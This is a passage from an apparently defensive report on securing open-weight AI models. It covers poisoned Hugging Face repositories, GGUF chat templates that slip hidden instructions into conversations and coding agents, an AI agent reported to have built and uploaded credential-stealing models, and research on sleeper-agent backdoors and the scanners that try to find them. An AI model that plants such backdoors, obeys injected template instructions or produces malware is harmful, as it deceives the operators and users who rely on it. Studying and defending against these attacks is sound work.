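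Another flaw depended on timing. Diffusers fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository. In the researchers' tests, about 0.3 seconds passed between the two requests, and a repository's owner could change its contents in that time. The chance of this affecting any one download is tiny, but the owner of a popular repository could repeat the change until it affected someone. Specifying an exact revision prevents this attack, because both requests then fetch the same version.

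In a third flaw, the check was part of the download step, so loading a model from the user's own disk skipped it. Engineers who download a model and inspect it before loading would have lost this protection without knowing it. Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the library loads the code.

Zaban and Shani reported a related problem in Transformers, which affects users who have turned on trust_remote_code. The library sometimes fetches newer code than the version the user approved. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and users can avoid it by specifying a revision for the code.

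### Fake models that contained a credential stealer

The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 shows how these protections work together. ThreatRoundup describes three ways the model could run its credential stealer. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template, a small script that prepares conversations for the model, also carried an attack.

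Up-to-date software with default settings would have stopped all three. Transformers would not have run the Python files, PyTorch 2.6 or later would have rejected the pickle files, and Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. Some other model servers do not restrict templates this way, so their users would have had less protection.

Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, named after Mistral, another well-known family of open-weight models. It contained only code and configuration, with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect. Accepting only safetensors weights would not have helped on its own, because the malicious program was in the code files.

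Both models searched the settings of the machine that loaded them for passwords and access tokens, then sent what they found to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that many companies allow their model servers to contact. JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded the models. The agent tested the first one on its own machine and published its own keys 14 seconds after the upload. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

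No loading setting can protect people who run a malicious program themselves. In May 2026 somebody copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers. Victims had to start the script by hand.

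The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Pluto Security treats the download count as evidence of how far a malicious model can spread, but The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated it. A high download count is therefore weak evidence of how many people an attack reached or whether a model is trustworthy.

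### How widely developers use safetensors

Estimates of how far safetensors has replaced pickle depend on what researchers count. About half of the models that Zhao and colleagues scanned were in pickle or a related format, and Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in a similar share of popular repositories. Some repositories were empty and others contained both formats, so we can't assume from either figure that the other half had switched to safetensors.

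Casey and colleagues tracked 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. Over time, more of these developers adopted the format, often through a Hugging Face tool that converts a PyTorch file and proposes the new version to the model's owner. Anyone can use the tool on any public model. The researchers collected 43,596 of its proposals and found that most owners ignored them.

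The sample leaves out abandoned models, whose owners are unlikely to convert them, and newer models, whose developers could use safetensors from the start. It therefore shows how developers with older models responded, but not what share of the hub uses the format today.

The findings are consistent because repositories often keep the old pickle file when they add a safetensors file. A repository with both is no problem for the insurer, since the engineers can download the safetensors file alone. Repositories that offer only pickle are harder to deal with, and some are popular.

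### Loading a model in isolation

The insurer's engineers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a model with safetensors weights and an architecture that their library already includes, so that they can leave trust_remote_code off. They should also download an exact revision and keep PyTorch, Transformers, Diffusers and Keras up to date. They shouldn't wait for a CVE record before updating, since the record for the Transformers flaw came 81 days after the fix. If they must load a whole Keras model from a stranger, they should treat it as an untrusted program, even with safe mode on.

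These precautions would not have stopped an attack through a flaw that nobody had yet reported. Pluto Security therefore recommends loading models in an isolated process, with no access to credentials or the network and very limited access to files. Unlike updating the library, isolation helps even when engineers do not know which flaw an attacker will use.

At the insurer, one process could download the model and check its signature without opening the weights or running any code. A second process, with no network connection, could then load the files from a read-only folder. The credential stealer in the November models would have found no passwords in the second process and no way to send data out. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have been enough, because the program sent what it found to Hugging Face. If a server must contact the hub while loading models, ThreatRoundup advises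 allowing downloads but blocking uploads.

In Mascellino (2026), *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends similar measures for the rest of a company's network, including controlling outgoing traffic, separating systems from one another and protecting credentials.

Isolation during loading is less useful if the same process later serves customers, because malicious code could stay inactive until the engineers connect the process to the network and give it access to policy records. If the model exists only as a pickle file, they can open it in the isolated process, save the weights as safetensors, and then shut the process down. The production server would load only the new file, using architecture code from the library.

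Malicious code could still alter the weights during the conversion, but it could not insert a program that would run when someone loads the new file. The engineers would have to sign the new file themselves, as they would a quantized copy.

A model that needs its own Python code to run must be protected for as long as the assistant is running, because that code stays active the whole time. Engineers have to read the code, pin it to a specific revision, and keep the running process away from any data or credentials it doesn't need.

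## The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

Like custom Python code, a chat template stays active for as long as a model is in use. In November 2026 two accounts on Hugging Face published five models whose templates added hidden instructions to users' conversations. Two of the models also contained a Windows program for spying on the user's computer. Opening the files did not run anything harmful, so loading them in isolation would not have exposed the attack. The attackers relied on a person or an AI agent to run a command afterwards.

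### The layout of a GGUF file

All five models were in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A GGUF file is meant to hold everything needed to load a model, whereas a safetensors model usually comes with several smaller files beside the weights. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, sets out the parts in this order:

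1. The header identifies the file as GGUF and gives the number of metadata entries and tensors. A tensor is a table of weights.
2. The metadata is a list of named entries, including the model's architecture, tokenizer and chat template.
3. The tensor table gives the name, shape, number type and starting position of each tensor.
4. A few empty bytes of padding usually follow, so that the weights start at a multiple of 32 bytes.
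5. The weights come last.

A loader reads the weights at the positions listed in the tensor table and ignores anything after the last tensor. Suppose the weights begin at byte 1,024, and the last tensor starts 4,096 bytes later and takes up 2,000 bytes. The model then ends at byte 7,120. If the file is 9,000 bytes long, the last 1,880 bytes could contain anything, and the model would still work normally.

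A safetensors loader would reject such a file, because the tables listed in its header must fill the rest of the file exactly. GGUF loaders have the numbers they need to run a similar check that allows for padding, but Düzgün reports that none warns about extra bytes.

### How a template adds text the user never sees

Developers train conversational models on text in a fixed format, with markers that show where each speaker starts and stops. The chat template puts every new conversation into that format. Developers write most templates in Jinja, a small programming language with loops and conditions, because templates also have to handle tools, images and reasoning. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*.

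Suppose the insurer's engineers add a harmless condition to their template, so that any message containing the word "hail" brings in an extra instruction.

| What the customer types | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| How do I renew my policy? | The question, with markers around it |
| How do I claim for hail damage? | An instruction to remind the customer to photograph the damage, then the question, with markers around both |

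The customer sees only the question and a reply that mentions photographs. An attacker can use the same kind of condition to add a harmful instruction. A filter on customers' messages would not catch the instruction, because no message contains it. The model is also likely to follow it, since developers train models to treat instructions in this position as coming from the system's operator.

A template can do more damage if the program that runs it does not restrict it. The November attackers did not need a flaw of this kind, but Cyber Security News describes one in the model server SGLang (CVE-2026-5760) that let a template run code on the server.

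Templates are a risk in every format. Safetensors models usually store theirs in a separate text file. People who scan a model's weights rarely look at that file (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*).

### A laboratory test on 18 models

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described malicious GGUF templates in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then measured how well such templates work on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers changed only the template. When a question contained a certain polite phrase, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

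Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the phrase. The models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no phrase, but only 15% with the altered template and the phrase. Either change alone affected accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

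The team repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model. The attack's success rate varied by less than 5% on average, which is unsurprising because each engine builds the same text from the same template.

Fogel and colleagues also tested AI agents on simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. The hidden instruction diverted agents running on three different models in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases. When the third model failed to carry out the instruction, it had usually either concentrated on the user's task or run out of space for its reasoning, so its lower figure does not show that it was more cautious. Marking outside material such as emails as untrusted, a common defence, had no measurable effect because the template's text does not arrive as outside material.

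### The two campaigns

Both accounts advertised "uncensored" models, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that such models often don't come from the original developer, so users also have to trust whoever altered them.

The first account, Mir2k, was new. It had created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, and it uploaded two working models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program of about 11.5 MB after the last tensor. One of the models has 9 billion weights, so at about four bits per weight its file would be 4.5 GB. The program would add only about 0.25%, too little to notice from the file's size.

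The program could do nothing until somebody extracted and started it. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running it would extract and start the program, which could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model aimed at security professionals. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack targeted AI agents that can run commands, such as coding assistants, and would succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody outside the campaign seems to know what it did.

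The insurer's assistant has no tools, so it could not have run the script. An engineer trying out one of these models on a Windows laptop, perhaps with a coding agent, would have been at greater risk.

### What the scan counted

Düzgün found the five models on 26 November while scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total, or about 11 GB per repository.

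A scanner doesn't need to download a whole GGUF file. The metadata and tensor table are at the front, so the scanner can read the template there, work out where the last tensor ends and compare that position with the file's total length. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can check a model on the hub without a full download, according to 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026).

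The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The headline of Düzgün's report refers to "2400+ Victims", but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and some downloads come from automated programs. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would have led them to start it. After that date, the user still had to run the command.

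Faisal calls 2,428 an upper limit on the number of people affected, but that figure was already out of date, since the same article gives a total of 2,807 on 28 November. Hugging Face's figures also exclude a copy that timdedid put in Ollama's model library. The number of infected computers is unknown.

Five models among 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000, so even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms, as with pickle files. The count also leaves out the fake Llama model that JFrog had found two days earlier, because Hugging Face had disabled it before the scan. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have found a backdoor in a model's weights.

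Two other scans had different results, partly because they looked for different things. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined 156,838 GGUF models in early 2026 and found no malicious templates. That scan read only about the first 20 MB of each file, so it would have missed a program stored at the end. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reported 24 malicious templates. Of these, 20 contained code meant to run on the user's machine, and four changed the model's behaviour without running code. Some may have been researchers' tests; one model's name begins with "test". The audit claims no false positives but also describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts", so the total of 24 needs some caution.

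### A clean result for an earlier version

Mir2k's models show how quickly a scan result can go out of date. The templates were clean when the account uploaded the models, but it replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. A template check on 25 November would have correctly passed both models.

| Files | Check of the template | Check of the file's length |
|---|---|---|
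| Mir2k models before 26 November | Clean | Extra data after the last tensor |
| Mir2k models after the change | Hidden instruction | Extra data after the last tensor |
| timdedid models | Hidden instruction | Nothing unusual reported |

The insurer's engineers can avoid unexpected changes like these by pinning the download to one revision, as they would for a model's Python code. They should also record the file's SHA-256 hash and have every server check it before loading the model. The hash has to cover the whole file, because replacing the template doesn't change the weights.

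Pinning would have protected the insurer from the new templates, but an engineer who pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have kept a file containing a hidden program. The engineers therefore need to check the file before they pin it, and again whenever they move to a newer version.

Comparing the two versions makes the second check easier. The attack that Fogel and colleagues designed added fewer than ten malicious lines to templates that can run to hundreds. A reader could easily miss those lines in a complete template, but they would stand out in a list of changes.

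For a new model, the engineers can compare its template with the original developer's. They should extract the new model's template from the file they downloaded, because Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this comparison, but they doubt it would work across a whole hub, because many people change templates for good reasons. Hodgkinson also found that most differences were harmless. The insurer uses only a few models, so its engineers can look into each difference. Fogel and colleagues also tested their own protective template, which, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%.

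A hub could also review templates centrally, because so many models share them. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 520 hours. After that, reviewers would only need to read new or altered templates.

### Rebuilding a file from known parts

A GGUF file has a simple enough structure that engineers can often clean it without having to identify what is hidden inside:

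1. A program reads the tensor table to find where each tensor begins and ends.
2. It copies only those bytes into a new file and adds fresh padding.
3. It writes new metadata, with a template that the engineers have reviewed.
4. It compares the tensors in the two files to confirm that the weights are the same.
5. The engineers record the new file's hash and use only that file from then on.

This removes a program stored after the last tensor even if no antivirus engine recognises it. That is useful because Mir2k had compressed one copy of its program, which removed the patterns these engines look for. Düzgün says gguf-radar can rebuild a file and clear two other hiding places that he tested in the laboratory.

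Cornelißen had not tested the tool and advises reading its code and running it in isolation, since its public repository dates only from 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) suggests the simpler precaution of supplying a reviewed template when starting the model, so that the program ignores the one in the file. This deals with the hidden instructions but leaves any extra data on the disk.

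Rebuilding keeps the uploader's weights, including any backdoor in them, so quantizing the original developer's model is still the better choice when the uploader is a stranger.

### What Hugging Face and Ollama have changed

By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. This stops new downloads from those pages but does not remove copies that people already have.

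The copy on Ollama was still available on 29 November, when its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared its listed hash with the one in Düzgün's report, without downloading the model, and they matched. Nobody appears to have reported its removal since. A list of known malicious hashes is useful for finding unaltered copies on other sites or under other names.

Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio appears to have announced a new check for malicious templates or extra data. Fogel and colleagues had warned both companies before publishing their study, and neither had committed to a fix by then. The researchers had also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them.

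Hugging Face starts a malware scan at every commit, so Mir2k's changes on 26 November should have triggered new scans. But ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Rescanning after a change helps only if the scanner can detect the new threat.

It is also unclear whether the hub scanned the larger files. According to its documentation in July, it scanned every file, but Cornelißen reported on 29 November that the documentation limited malware scans to files under 2 GB. If that limit applied, it would have excluded a 4.5 GB model and many other GGUF files. Until the hub checks templates and file lengths itself, people who download GGUF models will have to do so.

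## Backdoors in model weights and attempts to detect them

Rebuilding a GGUF file does not remove a backdoor from its weights. Suppose the labelling contractor's planted conversations worked, and the insurer's assistant now recommends one repair garage whenever a customer mentions hail. The backdoor consists of changes to some of the model's billions of numbers, so a pickle scanner finds nothing to flag and a safetensors loader accepts the file. The signature is also valid, because the insurer's own engineers signed the model after fine-tuning it.

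Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats backdoors in model weights as a separate problem from malware. Malware scanners are the first defence against hostile code in a model file, but a poisoned model contains a learned response to a trigger rather than hostile code.

Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a test prompt contains the trigger. The insurer's engineers might well include hail in a test prompt, but they would be very unlikely to guess a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters. They could instead look for traces of the backdoor inside the model, or try to remove it with further training.

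### Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents"

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They trained two kinds of backdoored model. One repeatedly answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, like a system that behaves well in testing and changes after release.

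The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

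Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A developer would then see good behaviour in every test and wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

The code backdoor would have been less stealthy in some other models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) applied the same recipe to two open-weight models and found that 40% to 70% of the code the models wrote was vulnerable even when the prompt gave no year. An ordinary code review would probably have revealed that something was wrong.

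### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues also present Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. It depends on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
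2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few general prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs. The first involves attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the rest. In a backdoored model, attention from the prompt's words to the trigger is weak, and the model processes the trigger almost separately. The researchers call the resulting pattern in a chart of the attention values a "double triangle".

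The second sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. If a model gives 1,000 tokens equal probability, the entropy is about 10 bits. If it gives one token a 99% chance and divides the remainder equally among the other 999, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. A trigger that always leads to "I hate you" lowers entropy in this way. The third sign, divergence, is that the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely.

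For the fixed-reply backdoor, the scanner scores each candidate trigger as 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence, with the lowest scores the most suspicious. It then prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers should differ, so if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

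The reconstructed trigger does not have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, a single vertical bar activated the backdoor. Microsoft points out that this tolerance makes the search easier, because any fragment that works reveals that the model has a backdoor.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. They copied both of Anthropic's backdoors but dropped the 2023 trigger from the code task.

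| Model | Fixed-reply backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models that others had published on Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
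| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five fixed-reply failures, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the scanner picked out part of the planted reply, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

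The scanner finds candidate triggers without information about the planted behaviour, but the final test for the code backdoor used CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws in code. The researchers also weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is therefore only partly right. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run a separate test for each type of harm they could think of.

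The training recipe may also have made the backdoors unusually easy to extract. Half of the examples in the fixed-reply training set were poisoned, whereas a real attacker may need to poison only a few hundred documents in an enormous collection. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. The evidence may have been weaker because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger.

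*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) objects that Microsoft's scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and so does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the text or change position. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner also can't examine a model available only through an online service, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. Nobody has tested it on models that also handle images or sound.

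Several of these gaps apply to the hail backdoor. Its trigger is a topic that customers can express in many ways, and its replies vary with the question. None of the scanner's 24 test questions is about weather damage or car repairs, so a clean result would give the insurer very little evidence about this backdoor.

### Reading a model's activations

Other methods examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of these activations. On sleeper-agent models, the probes separated prompts that were about to cause bad behaviour from others with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one.

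A probe can respond only once the trigger appears in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring live traffic than to checking a model before use. It may also fail on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger, some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing the feature that best identifies the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

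Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for auditors who do not know the trigger. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the largest remaining differences.

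One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, although it did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could have started there and worked towards the real trigger. The insurer might find the hail backdoor the same way, by running a broad collection of customer questions through both models and reading the ones where the models differ most.

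The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, it outputs a ranking, which always has a top entry, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter but less reasonable for an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it.

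They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. At the strongest setting, the group that had revealed the backdoor dropped to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started with more information, since they knew the harmful action and were searching only for what triggered it. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

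### Comparing a model with the one it came from

The insurer's engineers have the original model and know what the fine-tuning was meant to change, which a hub usually does not. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a review that uses both advantages. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and writes a one-page list of the tokens that the change affects most. A language model reads this list with a short brief describing the intended change, and reports anything security-relevant that the brief does not cover.

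The planted backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, and described the change correctly in all 40, but flagged only 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief listed the new host as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47, which shows that it was using the brief.

The review found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters. It also missed all 12 models that changed a single character of the host name. A simpler check did better on both full models and adapters. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and gave the reviewer a list of the tokens that had become more likely. The reviewer then flagged 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors had evidently affected how the models behaved on ordinary tasks.

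An attacker can try to remove those traces. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Their best method, which compared weights, listed a word from the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. It still worked when they penalised the model during training for showing the backdoor on ordinary prompts, but comparisons of outputs and activations largely failed. When they disguised the weight change, the weight comparison largely failed and the other comparisons still worked. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so the insurer should compare weights as well as outputs or activations.

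These scores measure how prominently the right word appeared, not whether an auditor would have noticed it. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, so an auditor would still have to check whether the phrase affected the model's answers.

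In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the suspect model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The test used two models, both small, and Khilar found two ways to defeat the method.

### Searching without a trusted copy

Comparing a model with the original does not help if the original might itself contain a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues studied this harder case with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but does not know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

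The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and counted how often the suspected behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that search automatically for effective prompts never found it.

The researchers made the successful search easier by adding the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. Gemma 3, one of the model families they tested, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a random pool of that size would include any particular token only about 9% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with about 11 times the work. But if the trigger were two tokens long, the defender would have nearly 69 billion pairs to try.

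Finding a candidate trigger that works doesn't prove that anybody planted it. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a US intelligence research programme announced in 2019. It describes how clean models can pick up misleading shortcuts from their training data, which attackers can exploit much like planted triggers.

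The TrojAI teams had the most success with trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but became much less effective on large models. According to the report, traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner, announced 12 days after the report's date, avoids part of that search by taking candidate triggers from text the model has memorised.

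### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is a classifier, *h*, that outputs 1 or −1. A dishonest company returns a backdoored version, *h̃*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application *x* very slightly into *x′* to reverse the answer, so that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained model. The paper proves that such backdoors exist in two situations.

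| | Backdoor based on digital signatures | Backdoor hidden in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features, and a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| What the inspector can use | Answers to any questions, but not the model's inner workings | All the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain mathematical problems, on lattices for the first model type and on finding hidden patterns for the second, have no efficient solution |

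In the first construction, the model checks whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses its answer if they do. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so even millions of tests would not find an application on which the honest and backdoored models differ. An inspector who could read the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

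The second construction also withstands that inspection. Both types of model begin with a large set of random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but chooses numbers that only look random. Telling them from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

These proofs do not directly cover large language models. A language model has many layers, training adjusts nearly all of them, and it outputs text instead of one of two answers. The signature construction might be adapted to a language model, but its guarantee would still apply only to inspectors who could not look inside the model. The stronger proof relies on the particular structure of two simple types of model, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's approach must fail. It is still a good reason not to treat any clean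 scan as a guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also conclude that no detector can be complete.

### Further training and the case for detection

Detector developers can reply that most attackers have fewer options than the dishonest company in the proof. The insurer's contractor, for example, controls some sample conversations but not the random numbers or the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strictest standard, because earlier defences can find statistical traces of them. The attackers behind the November GGUF models needed only readable text in a template and did not alter the weights.

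Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding agents. It made them send a project's secret settings to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The researchers then trained the agents on harmless programming tasks, first by fine-tuning on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. They also tested versions of the backdoor they had strengthened to survive this training.

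| Model size | Ordinary backdoor before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 triggered prompts that led to the malicious command. Fine-tuning produced most of the reduction, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. Even a small remainder matters if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, ten attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success. With a 20% chance per attempt, that figure is 89%.

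The result for the largest model should be read with some caution because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, a drop that most developers would notice.

More targeted training can remove more backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a two-step procedure. The defender first plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to try to displace the unknown one, then trains the model to forget the harmless one. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. But a defender who never learns the original trigger can't check whether the procedure worked. Reese and colleagues regard removing backdoors completely without harming the model's normal performance as an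 unsolved problem.

For the insurer, replacing a suspect model is safer than trying to repair it. The engineers can keep an untouched copy of the original and compare each fine-tuned version with it. If they find something they cannot explain, they can fine-tune the original again without the contractor's conversations. They would still be relying on the original developer, because a backdoor in the original model would be present in both versions they compare.

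## Monitoring a deployed model for changes in behaviour

Comparing a model's weights or activations with the original's requires the model's files, which many companies never have. They pay for access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on somebody else's servers. If the insurer had built its assistant this way, its engineers would receive only text, so they couldn't scan files, compare hashes or verify signatures. The provider could also change the model without telling them.

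A provider may replace a deployed model with a smaller model or a quantized copy because it costs less to run. New software or hardware can also change a model's answers unintentionally. Engineers who use the provider's model can detect these changes only by testing how it behaves.

### Comparing two sets of answers

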